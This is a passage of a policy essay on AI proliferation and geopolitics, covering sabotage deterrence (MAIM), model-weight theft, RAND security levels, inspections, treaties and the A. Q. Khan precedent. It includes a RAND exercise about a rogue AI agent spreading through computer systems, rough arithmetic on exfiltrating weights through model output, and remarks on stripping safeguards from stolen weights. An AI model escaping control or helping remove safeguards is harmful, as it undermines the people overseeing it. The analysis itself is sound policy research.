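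In *Import AI 430*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Clark quotes four variables that shape a state's decision to attack: the kind of shift in power it expects, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth, a decisive military advantage, rapid change and a lasting reward for whoever gets there first. It is less likely if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a lagging country can still hope to catch up.

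Theft reduces two of these pressures. A country that can copy the leader's model has less reason to expect a lasting disadvantage, and an attack meant to keep the model out of everyone's hands is less effective once copies exist. Theft may also increase the fourth pressure, since a government that discovers the theft could take it as proof that its rival is hostile.

The finding about monopolies points to a danger missing from the futility argument. If the leader learned that another state had stolen its best model, it might attack the thief. The leader doesn't count its own copy as a threat, so it would see only one dangerous holder, and disabling that holder would remove the whole danger. With the numbers used earlier, the attack would remove 20 points of risk, compared with 10 for escalation. The thief's data centres would be the natural target, because destroying them would keep the thief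 from using the model on a large scale even if the file survived. If the thief had nuclear weapons, the figure for escalation would be well above 10.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely such attacks are. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and Demelash at the low end. None of them has direct evidence, since no state is known to have attacked a rival to keep it from building more advanced AI.

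Rendall and colleagues mostly doubt that the threat of sabotage deters. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. They also question whether a state could eliminate a rival's programme, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it were evident that a rival's AI was improving itself at explosive speed.

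That exception matters a great deal because it is close to the situation that MAIM is about. A stolen copy would also reassure rivals least then, because it would go out of date so quickly. So the threat of an open attack is weak against ordinary AI development and much stronger against a recursion that rivals can see, though it is difficult to see one in time.

Threats of covert sabotage are more believable than threats of overt sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands prepare to disrupt their rivals' technology even when little is at stake. They add that the risk of sabotage can deter a developer whether or not the developer could trace the attack. But covert sabotage is also the kind most likely to cause only a delay, so developers have less reason to fear it.

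### One thief, several states or a public leak

If only one government has a stolen copy of a model, the threat of sabotage still deters, because the developer and the thief both have a lot to lose. The thief has less reason to attack the developer, at least while it expects to steal the next model too, but the developer's government has a new reason to threaten the thief. A third country without a copy would have to threaten both projects at once, because an attack on either would help the other.

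The theft also leaves the leader with less to gain from finishing. The leader might therefore accept a limit on recursion more readily than before, provided it believed the thief would accept the same limit. Secrecy makes such an agreement less likely, because a developer that doesn't know about the theft still expects the full gain from finishing, and nobody can bargain with a thief they haven't identified.

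If several states hold dangerous models, the threat of sabotage still deters mainly the largest project. Attacking one of five or six equally dangerous holders would rarely be worth the risk of war, but a threat to attack the one or two with enough chips to build a successor model would still be credible, especially if they had begun a recursion, in which AI develops more capable AI.

Getting all the large projects to stop together is harder. Each government would value stopping less because another secret holder might be carrying on. In that case, shown in the third row of the table, the leader carries on unless it thinks sabotage has more than a 78 per cent chance of succeeding, and few threats could be that convincing. If threats failed, states might still use sabotage to slow one another down.

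After a public leak, the threat of sabotage does almost nothing to deter misuse. Suppose a terrorist group values success at 100 and would lose only 2 if someone seized its chips. If the authorities have a 20 per cent chance of finding the group and a 90 per cent chance of then disabling it, the group has an 18 per cent chance of being stopped. Its expected payoff from carrying on is 0.82 × 100 − 0.18 × 2, or about 82, and threatening the company that trained the model would not change that. If the leaked model is itself uncontrollable, threatening any one holder is about as useless.

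The leak doesn't protect the developer's next model, since other powers would have much the same reason to threaten to sabotage a recursion. For the model that has already escaped, states would need another way to limit the harm. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that export controls and similar tools may only buy time, and that in the long run controlling the models matters less than controlling whatever turns them into harm. For a model that can help design a pathogen, that would include the laboratory equipment and materials needed to make one.

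## Stronger weight security and its effect on sabotage

If a rival's AI model leaks, the threat of sabotage becomes less useful to a state that relies on it, because disabling the rival's project would remove less of the danger. So a government that might one day want to cripple a rival's AI project should hope that the rival keeps its model weights secure until then.

A state that fears domination would want the model secured against everyone but itself, since it would like to steal the model too. A state whose main fear is misuse would be better off if nobody stole it. There is a nuclear precedent for wanting a rival to have good security. Brundage recalls in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the United States and Russia worked closely to secure nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union collapsed, because almost nobody gains from unsecured ones.

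### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report defines the five levels usually used to measure weight security. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that a developer should be able to stop, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, records of who opens sensitive files |
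| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight layers |

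The same intelligence service can appear in both of the last two rows, because it may be able to run more than a hundred routine operations a year but only a handful that get its full attention. A company at level 4 could therefore fend off a foreign service for years and still lose its weights once that country's leaders made stealing them a priority.

RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that the measures needed to stop the most capable attackers might take around five years to develop. The experts it interviewed disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought level 3 measures would keep out anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state.

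### Where the leading companies stand

Faisal relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, which cited two people familiar with security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, that both companies are at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

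That complaint is fair, but Anthropic's own account is not much more reassuring. Its August 2026 risk report treated sophisticated insiders, and state hackers using previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer could yet stop them. Leaving out insiders matters most for the futility argument, because an employee who believes that everyone should have the model is one of the most likely causes of a public leak.

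Contractors are another weak point. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, cites reports that an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April through access meant for an outside contractor, on the day Anthropic released the model to selected users. The group could use the model, which is a much smaller loss than theft of the weights.

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that both companies are now hiring from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. Their earlier plans postponed defenses against state attackers. According to an older essay, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, only Anthropic said it aimed to protect its weights from states, and it gave no credible plan for doing so. Google DeepMind's plans stopped at level 4 and applied that level only to AI that could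 fully automate AI research. By then a rival would already have its strongest reason to steal the model or sabotage the project.

### What the highest level would cost

No one seems to have published what level 5 would cost. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks spending on staff and equipment matters less than the time a company would lose. If fewer employees can use the weights, fewer can contribute to the work, and if teams can't discuss their methods with one another, they solve problems more slowly. RAND's version of level 5 would even forbid engineers from connecting an outside device to the isolated network to fix a serious fault in a running service.

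How much research speed is worth giving up for security depends on how likely theft is. Suppose the United States leads by six months and a theft would wipe out that lead. Security measures that slow research by 10 per cent lose 1.2 months of progress a year, so they are worthwhile if they cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. Measures that slow research by 25 per cent lose three months a year and would have to cut the chance by more than 50 points. The real thresholds are probably higher, because a thief short of chips would not catch up completely. But this calculation leaves out the danger of misuse, which would justify giving up more speed.

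Security measures that slow development are riskier for a company than for a country. Brundage writes that no leading developer is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so one that slowed down alone could lose its place within a year, perhaps to a nearby company with worse security. He considers a measure that halved a company's speed untenable, though he thinks most measures would slow it far less. The risk of falling behind is a good reason for governments to impose the same rules on every leading developer. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

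Hendrycks and colleagues add that tighter security could force out researchers. At most American AI companies, they say, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Sending them away would give other countries the benefit of their skills, and moving everyone else to an isolated site would alarm rivals.

### Can anyone keep weights from a determined state?

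In their MAIM paper, Hendrycks and colleagues call security that could keep out a superpower implausible, but Brundage thinks it is possible for model weights. They disagree partly because they want to protect different things. The MAIM paper is about closing every avenue of espionage, while Brundage concedes that most research ideas will leak, since an engineer can remember one and explain it in a sentence or two.

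Weights are different because the file is huge and hardly anyone needs direct access to it. Customers and most researchers only need to send the model questions and get answers. A developer could therefore keep the weights in something like a vault, connected by a few closely monitored cables that carry only approved kinds of data, and require several people to agree before any copy leaves. Brundage points to the companies that use secret keys to certify the identity of websites. Those keys would be worth billions to a thief, yet the companies routinely protect them while billions of people rely on the certificates.

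A limit on outgoing data protects an unreleased model much better than one sold to the public. Suppose a developer's staff run an unreleased model in 1,000 sessions at once, and each session produces 50 tokens a second at about four bytes per token. That comes to about 17 gigabytes of text a day. A thief who could hide data in 1 per cent of that text would need about two years to steal a 2-trillion-parameter model, even after compressing the file to a sixteenth of its size. If the company sold the same model to the public and ran 100,000 sessions at once, the thief would need about a week.

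RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups may be right about different models. Going by the arithmetic, the limits suit unreleased models better, and those are also the most valuable to steal.

Brundage makes a good case that model weights can be secured against theft by a state, but nobody has shown such security working for a frontier model. Some of the technology was unfinished when he wrote, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5. He singled out confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even while a chip is processing it, and said the available versions could not yet handle the weights of the largest commercial models. A determined state can also spend a great deal on an attack. Brundage mentions reports that the Stuxnet attack cost around a billion dollars, and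 it got into a plant that Iran had taken serious steps to protect.

### Strong enough for gangs, weak enough for spies

Better security is a problem for MAIM because a state can't threaten a project it can't see into or disrupt. Barnett and Scher point out that MAIM therefore has the odd requirement that security keep out non-state actors but not rival states. They add that a state must be able to detect a dangerous project and respond within the project's breakout time, which is the time it needs to advance secretly beyond what its rivals will tolerate. They also ask whether sabotage can work repeatedly. Each attack shows the victim a weakness to repair, so the attackers might eventually run out of methods.

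The requirement is roughly level 3 on RAND's scale, and no higher. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend almost exactly this level, with protection against well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders but not against the most capable states. The leading companies are already close to it, though they were aiming for stronger security and fell short.

This arrangement is fragile, because a gang that couldn't steal the model from its developer might still steal it from a state that had stolen it. Gangs may also need less help over time. As AI makes it easier to find software flaws, breaking into a level 3 company may no longer take a state's resources in 2027, as it did in 2024. A company that stayed at level 3 would then be vulnerable to gangs as well as spies.

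### Theft, tampering and destruction

The requirement becomes easier to meet if one treats security as several separate properties. RAND's levels deal only with the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. RAND says that protecting a model's integrity and availability also matters but leaves both out of its report. A model loses integrity when someone tampers with it or its training, and it loses availability when the developer can't use it, which is mainly what a missile would cause.

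| Protection against | Typical measures | What a rival loses |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Limits on outgoing data, few people with direct access | The chance to copy the model and test it |
| Tampering | Regular checks of software, trusted suppliers, close watch on insiders | Most ways to sabotage a project covertly |
| Destruction | Underground sites, spare power, several data centres | A credible threat of open attack |

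A developer can protect its model weights well and still be vulnerable to sabotage. Its data centres need electricity and cooling, and the buildings are visible in satellite images. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists power disruptions, physical attacks and cyberattacks as the most acute threats to AI data centres. Securing the weights does little to prevent power disruptions or physical attacks.

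Protection against destruction is also the slowest and most expensive kind. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. They estimate that an underground one could take three to five times as long to build, and that burying a project's chips could bring its cost to several hundred billion dollars. They also say that adding many more chips later would be prohibitively difficult. They compare such fortification to missile defences, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit in 1972 so that each would stay vulnerable to the other, and they want a similar understanding for data centres. A state could accept this vulnerability and still guard its weights as closely as it liked.

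Tight weight security could make sabotage more effective. RAND advises developers to keep every copy of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. If a developer followed that advice, an attacker would have fewer copies to destroy, although a careful developer would still keep a backup in separate secure storage.

The middle row is the problem, because many measures against theft also prevent tampering. Hackers can't easily corrupt a training run on an isolated network. Checks on employees catch saboteurs as well as thieves, and buying hardware and software only from a few trusted suppliers closes a route that an intelligence service could use for either purpose. A developer that reached level 5 would therefore remove most of the covert options on the escalation ladder, leaving rivals to choose between doing nothing and attacking openly.

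That makes sabotage riskier. In the earlier example, each holder had a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and an attack had to remove more than 10 points of risk to justify the danger of war. Suppose that threshold applies to an open attack, and that a covert one has to remove only more than 2 points because it is less likely to start a war. An open attack on a tightly guarded project with no other holders then gives the saboteur a net gain of 10 points (20 − 10). Covert sabotage of a poorly guarded project gives a net gain of 14 points if there are two equally dangerous holders, 10.8 if there are three and 8.2 if there are four. So the saboteur would prefer its rival to have weak security if no more than three parties end up with the model, and strong security if more do.

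Those numbers are invented, but they illustrate why MAIM's supporters and people worried about leaks can reach opposite conclusions about the same lax company. The comparison also assumes that covert sabotage works as well as an open attack. Covert sabotage usually only causes a delay, so the saboteur may prefer a well-guarded rival even with fewer holders.

Brundage's version of security, which protects the weights but still lets research ideas leak, suits a saboteur better than RAND's level 5 does. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an intelligence service can spy on most AI companies with only an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program. If that remained true, rivals who couldn't copy a company's model could still spy on its researchers' conversations. But to use the stolen ideas, they would have to train their own model in a large data centre that others could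 see and attack.

### Inspections in place of spies

If a developer shut out spies as well as thieves, its rivals would need another way to learn what it was doing. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. They model these inspections on the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to check on military activity. Inspections could also prevent mistaken attacks on data centres that only serve ordinary customers.

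Aerial photographs can show a missile base, but not the software that matters in a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine a project's code and commands on site and report only whether the project was following the agreed rules. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. The host could wipe the AI inspector afterwards, whereas a human inspector might remember trade secrets.

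Such an inspection needn't weaken protection against theft. A 2,000-gigabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, while a yes-or-no answer contains one. Even a report of several pages would be far too small to hide the weights in, though it could give away a research idea. It is harder to make the inspection system trustworthy to both sides. The host would worry that a foreign government had hidden spying software in it, and the foreign government would worry that the host had altered it to give the answer it wanted. Both would have to examine the system before it went in and be able to confirm afterwards that nobody had changed it.

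Inspections also have to be frequent. If a project could reach a dangerous level in six months, and its rivals would need two months to confirm the problem and act, inspectors would have to visit at least every four months. An intelligence recursion might happen faster, which would require permanent monitoring. Inspectors can check only the sites they know about, so they could miss many AI systems doing research across ordinary data centres.

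Unlike inspections, spying doesn't need the host's permission. A government can expel inspectors, and might do so just when it had something to hide. But expelling them would warn its rivals, and a project whose data centre remained open to attack would have good reason to avoid that. Inspections could therefore replace much of what rivals lose when a developer improves its weight security, provided that the developer doesn't also put its chips out of reach of attack. Negotiating the terms of inspections would still be much harder than tapping a phone.

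### Threatening the thief

A government can also discourage theft by promising to punish it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the field should do next, using scores from more than 20 experts in industry, government and civil society. Its summary tables put a national strategy for deterring foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI first for importance, though a later heading puts it tenth. Confidential computing came fourth, and tamper-proof hardware for storing weights came eighth.

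The strategy is not on the list of the ten most cost-effective priorities, perhaps because it would need many parts of the government to agree. The United States has not said what it would do if another country stole an American company's weights. Gekker and colleagues think that a rival could reasonably see stealing them as an acceptable risk, especially as the weights belong to private companies. They propose a detailed, mostly secret policy for officials and a shorter, vaguer public warning, with penalties such as economic sanctions.

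They see two main difficulties. American agencies can usually work out who was behind a major cyberattack, but proving it in public is harder, so a thief can deny responsibility. A warning might also backfire by revealing to other countries which assets are most valuable and how worried Washington is about losing them.

The threat would mainly deter governments, and would do little to prevent a leak by an employee or a theft that the victim never noticed. But it doesn't need to prevent every theft to be useful to a saboteur, because it matters a lot to the saboteur whether two actors or five have the weights.

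Gekker and colleagues want to deter sabotage as well as theft. This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on sabotage, and they don't discuss the conflict. If the United States promised severe punishment for any interference with its AI companies, China would have more reason not to attack a dangerous American project. The United States could reduce the conflict by reserving its harshest penalties for a state that passed on stolen weights or let them leak. A government that had already stolen a model would then have a strong reason to guard its copy.

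## Joint nonproliferation or acceptance of diffusion

Better security can slow the spread of a model, but nobody can recall the copies once several parties have them. A state that can't disable every holder could work with its rivals to keep the number of holders small and put pressure on anyone who refuses to cooperate. Or it could stop trying to control who has the model and prepare for a world in which many people do.

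### What rivals have in common

Although they were Cold War rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union both opposed the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. The political scientist James Fearon thinks something similar could happen with AI. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to end the great powers' fear of each other's nuclear weapons. He sees a bigger danger in AGI helping individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. If people everywhere could design and release a deadly pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's 8 billion would try. He worries slightly less about governments, because they fear retaliation and would struggle to keep their own people from getting sick.

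Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States could urge China to guard its AI chips. In their view, the United States would do this to protect itself, as it did when its Nunn–Lugar programme helped Russia secure weapons and enriched uranium after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Two states probably have the strongest shared interest in stopping a dangerous model from spreading when both already have it. If only one has it, the other gives something up by promising not to steal it. The early nuclear age followed this pattern. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. China tested a bomb in 1964, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 counted it among the five states allowed to have one (though China didn't join until 1992). A government that wanted a model to spread might likewise want to stop the spread once it has stolen a copy.

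But joint limits would burden the United States and China differently. Mazarr writes that Chinese experts see long-term advantages in open-source models, which could win China a central place in the world's AI networks. China would therefore give up more than the United States would under an agreement not to publish dangerous weights, since leading American companies already keep theirs private. American chip controls also target China, so its government has little reason to help Washington track chips.

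### Chips, information and safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three kinds of control to keep weaponisable AI from terrorists and small pariah states. The most developed is "compute security", which means knowing where every advanced AI chip is. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with good records could get exemptions if they reported each resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check the number of chips against the number declared, and cameras that reveal tampering, like those nuclear inspectors use, would monitor the sites between visits. Officials would also check that owners had scrapped obsolete chips.

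The chips themselves could help limit smuggling. With new firmware (the code closest to the hardware), a chip could estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known places. That is usually enough to identify the country, and the chip could shut down if it was in the wrong one. It could also require regular permission to keep running, or refuse to connect to chips that aren't on an approved list. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

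Imperfect chip tracking may be enough to stop groups from training competitive frontier models but not from running stolen ones. Suppose the world had 10 million chips like Nvidia's B200 and inspectors lost track of one in a thousand. The 10,000 missing chips would have less than a third of the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site, so nobody could train a competitive frontier model on them. But about 600 groups could each run a stolen model on 16 of them. Tracking also wouldn't stop a group from renting registered chips, so cloud companies would have to check their customers too.

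To protect information, they first propose the moderate level of weight security described earlier. They also want governments to let AI companies vet job applicants more thoroughly, and to warn the companies about hackers' methods and about people whom other developers have fired as security risks. A company could also announce that it has hidden backdoors in its weights, which might deter a thief from using the weights even if the claim were false. Internationally, they want states to ban the release of weights for any model as capable as an expert virologist. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which almost every country has joined, as a precedent.

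What Hendrycks and colleagues call AI security concerns people who use a model through its developer. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter questions and answers, and check the identity of scientists who need fuller access. Hendrycks and colleagues would also require government tests of these safeguards and make developers partly liable if someone uses their AI to cause a disaster. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, so they do nothing about copies that have already leaked. The safeguards still matter because guarding the weights would be pointless if a terrorist could get the same help from a public chatbot.

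### When accumulating risks make cooperation pay

Rivals could share an interest in these controls and still fail to adopt them. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study why. Its model of the United States and China starts as a prisoner's dilemma played once. Cooperation by both would produce the most economic growth, but the stable result is mutual sabotage. Root then adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation.

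An example with invented numbers that are not Root's shows how such risks could change a state's choice. Two states each choose between restraint, which includes guarding weights and chips closely, and racing, which doesn't. If both choose restraint, each gains 3. If both race, each gains 1. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gains 0. Each state therefore gains more by racing, whatever its rival does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race.

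Suppose each racing state also lets copies of its models leak, and the people who get them do d units of harm to each of the two states. If its rival holds back, a state gets 5 − d by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 1 − 2d by racing and −d by holding back.

| Harm to each state from one state's racing (d) | Stable result |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Both race |
| Between 1 and 2 | One races and the other holds back |
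| More than 2 | Both hold back |

Leaked models can do a lot of harm because the copies last. If the leaks from one year of racing do 0.4 units of harm every year afterwards, a government that looks one year ahead will race, while one that adds up six years of harm will count 2.4 units and hold back.

Cooperation in this example requires a large danger that would harm both states, that their leaders expect, and that one state's restraint would reduce. The last condition fails after a public leak, because a racing state can't give the model to people who already have it. For a single great catastrophe, restraint also matters less as the number of holders grows. If ten parties each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing one, an eleventh adds 3.5 percentage points to the total risk, but a thirty-first adds only 0.4. For crimes that can be repeated, each new holder adds as much harm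 as the last, so there is reason to limit their number for much longer.

A companion RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two identical countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development, which means spending less on preventing accidents and misuse. The model assumes that exactly one of them will develop AGI and that both judge the benefits and risks alike. When the perceived risks are larger than the advantage of being first, the countries may still accelerate, but an agreement between them becomes more stable. Theft should make an agreement more stable too, because it reduces the advantage of being first.

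The weak point is the assumption that both countries judge the risks alike. If the American government feared a leaked model and the Chinese government didn't, they would have different incentives, and the United States might end up restraining itself alone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect to lose by it. For example, if a state expects to lose 5 by leading and 20 by following, it will try to lead. Voluntary pauses fail in this model because they don't change those payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* argues that fear of a rival's decisive advantage is as good a reason to cooperate as to race, and that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, carries much less catastrophic risk than racing. Both papers could be right, since an agreement would help everyone, but only if it changed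 what a state could expect to gain by cheating.

### A treaty that keeps force in reserve

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using today's AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but left everyone else free to continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

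The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about one five-hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Members would locate existing chips and track new ones, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research that could make cheating harder to detect or advance AI towards superintelligence without large training runs.

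Scher and colleagues want their treaty to attract other countries with security guarantees and access to AI data centres for permitted uses. For countries that refuse, they list export controls, economic sanctions, visa bans and, last, disrupting the development of superintelligence "if needed". They believe that a sufficiently worried coalition could either bring other developers in or suppress their work enough to make it harmless. The treaty therefore keeps something like sabotage as the last resort of a group that includes the two states most likely to fight over it.

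Joint force could also remain worthwhile for longer as copies spread. In the earlier example, each holder had a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and an attack had to remove more than 10 percentage points of risk, so attacks were worthwhile only with four holders or fewer. If both superpowers backed an attack on a weak country, the danger of a great-power war would be much smaller, so an attack could be justified by a smaller reduction in risk. With a threshold of 2 points instead of 10, an attack would be worthwhile with up to eleven holders.

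The coalition has no such advantage if the United States or China cheats. The other would then face the same choice as under MAIM, which is presumably why the draft leaves room for each to check the other's compliance independently. Scher and colleagues also concede that the United States would lose its lead, that inspections could expose secrets, and that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. They warn that waiting could make the treaty impossible to enforce, because chips may spread and AI may start to improve itself quickly.

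The draft treaty would do little about a small group with a stolen model. Six B200 chips can hold a compressed 2-trillion-parameter model, and they count as about 15 H100s, just under the treaty's limit. Removing the model's safeguards would take about one-eightieth of the computing that requires approval. Scher and colleagues designed the treaty to prevent superintelligence, and these gaps matter much less for that purpose.

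Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote for Kreps and colleagues' collection, doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI, because civilian and military uses are so entwined that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. They instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies would have reason to join so that they could sell to governments and avoid exclusion from rich markets. Such a cartel could require members to secure their model weights well, and checking this would be easier than checking what each model is for.

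### How much spread is too much

A coalition can keep the number of holders down without disabling all of them, but it must disable them faster than they pass on copies. If it disables half the holders each year, and each of the rest gives a copy to one new party on average, the number stays the same. If it disables only a fifth each year, the number grows when more than a quarter of the remaining holders each give a copy to a new party.

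Joint enforcement should easily cope with a few governments that guard their copies. After a public leak, one post can create thousands of holders in a day, and no police force could keep up. Enforcement against misuse would probably fail long before a public leak, once copies reached groups that had no large data centre and sold them on. Enforcement against building a more powerful successor could continue even after a public leak, because that still takes a site too large to hide easily.

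A single holder can defeat enforcement if it has nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that even a state with an enormous advantage in industry and AI would have little ability to take over, or even coerce, a country like North Korea. The coalition could still use sanctions and secret sabotage against a nuclear-armed state, but bombing its data centres would hardly be an acceptable risk.

The number of copies also limits any response to an AI system that has escaped human control. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants had to respond to a major cyberattack that a rogue AI agent might have launched. Many thought current capabilities were insufficient. They said that an agent, if responsible, might have spread so widely through computer systems that an effective response was "nearly impossible". They also stressed identifying the attacker quickly, since the right response depends on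 whether it is a government or a machine. These are players' judgments about an invented scenario, but they are consistent with the point that force works best early, while there are few copies to find.

### The Khan network

The closest historical test is the spread of stolen designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In the early 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with Urenco's designs, which helped the country enrich uranium for weapons. From 1987 his network sold designs and parts to Iran, and later to Libya and North Korea.

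Other states responded differently to each of the four holders.

| Holder | What other states did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | India considered bombing the enrichment plant but held back, and American sanctions came and went | Tested nuclear weapons in 1998 |
| Libya | Secret talks, then interception of a shipment | Gave up its programme in 2003 |
| North Korea | Talks, sanctions | Tested a bomb in 2006 and revealed an enrichment plant in 2010 |
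| Iran | Sanctions, negotiation, sabotage, air strikes | No known bomb, but it may have kept enough uranium for several |

Pakistan shows how other interests can undermine enforcement. The United States cut off aid in 1979 because of the enrichment programme, but restored it two years later, when it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. It cut off aid again in 1990, but by then A. Q. Khan's network had sold centrifuge technology to Iran. A coalition against AI proliferation would probably face similar choices whenever an important ally had a stolen model.

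Libya is the clearest success. It opened talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003. In October, officials stopped the ship *BBC China* and found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. In December the Libyan government renounced its weapons programmes, and American aircraft later flew much of the equipment out. Libya had little to lose by giving up its nuclear programme, which was far from producing a bomb, and it wanted an end to its isolation.

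Negotiation also limited Iran for a while. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and cut its stock of enriched uranium by 98 per cent. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later resumed enrichment well beyond its limits. Sabotage began with Stuxnet, before the agreement, and air strikes followed in 2025. North Korea already had a plutonium programme when it acquired Khan's centrifuges, so the stolen designs gave it a second route to the bomb.

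Between 1987 and 2003 the network is known to have supplied three states, about one every five years, and enforcement could cope with that pace. The designs spread slowly because a buyer also needed special metals, precise machine tools and thousands of working centrifuges, and each purchase gave investigators a lead. American intelligence recruited informants in the network and reportedly used them to pass faulty parts to its customers. An AI project that wants to build a successor to a stolen model has a similar weakness, because it must buy and power many thousands of chips.

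Files are harder to contain than machines. Swiss investigators found electronic designs for a nuclear warhead on computers belonging to members of Khan's network. The Swiss government had the files destroyed, but no one could be sure there were no other copies. A warhead design is useless without fissile material, though, whereas a stolen model is a finished product that someone with 16 chips can run. The Khan case is therefore a good guide to how large AI projects spread, but it greatly understates the risk of misuse.

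### Living with the spread

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, doesn't rely on limiting who has advanced AI. It draws on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and keep developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster however the race goes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards.

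This strategy can still work after a theft. If China stole an American model, the United States would need better defences against what China could do with it, but it wouldn't have to find the copy. The strategy is less useful against terrorists, because it mainly addresses rival states and the wars they might start.

Mazarr's plan covers more of the dangers. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would give one country complete control. In biology, for instance, discoveries would still need testing, and new products would still need factories. He thinks the more likely danger is a growing series of separate incidents, such as a group using AI to make a pathogen, an attack on the power grid, or a system causing harm on its own. Attacking another great power's data centres would do nothing about most of these.

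He recommends that the United States and China promise each other not to attack AI projects and work together on fears they share, such as terrorists making biological weapons. He also recommends that the United States gather better intelligence on rivals' progress and on who is behind attacks, and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. His plan centres on resilience, which includes stronger infrastructure and cybersecurity, training for the public, and practice in running essential services when computers fail.

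The dispute is mainly about how suddenly AI will change the balance of power. Mazarr accepts that a single, obvious threshold could frighten a state into attacking. An intelligence recursion could be such a threshold, and a promise of restraint would then do little good. But the ease of stealing models makes the gradual change he expects more plausible, at least until a recursion begins.

A state might also invest in resilience for selfish reasons. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail whatever safety devices people add. If AI incidents become common, Jackson writes, countries will compete on AI's benefits minus the damage. In a made-up example, a country that gains 100 from AI each year and loses 40 to accidents and attacks does worse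 than one that gains 80 and loses 10. Jackson thinks a country could therefore lose the race to advanced AI and still benefit more overall. Wide diffusion strengthens the argument because more people can cause damage.

### Buying time and using it

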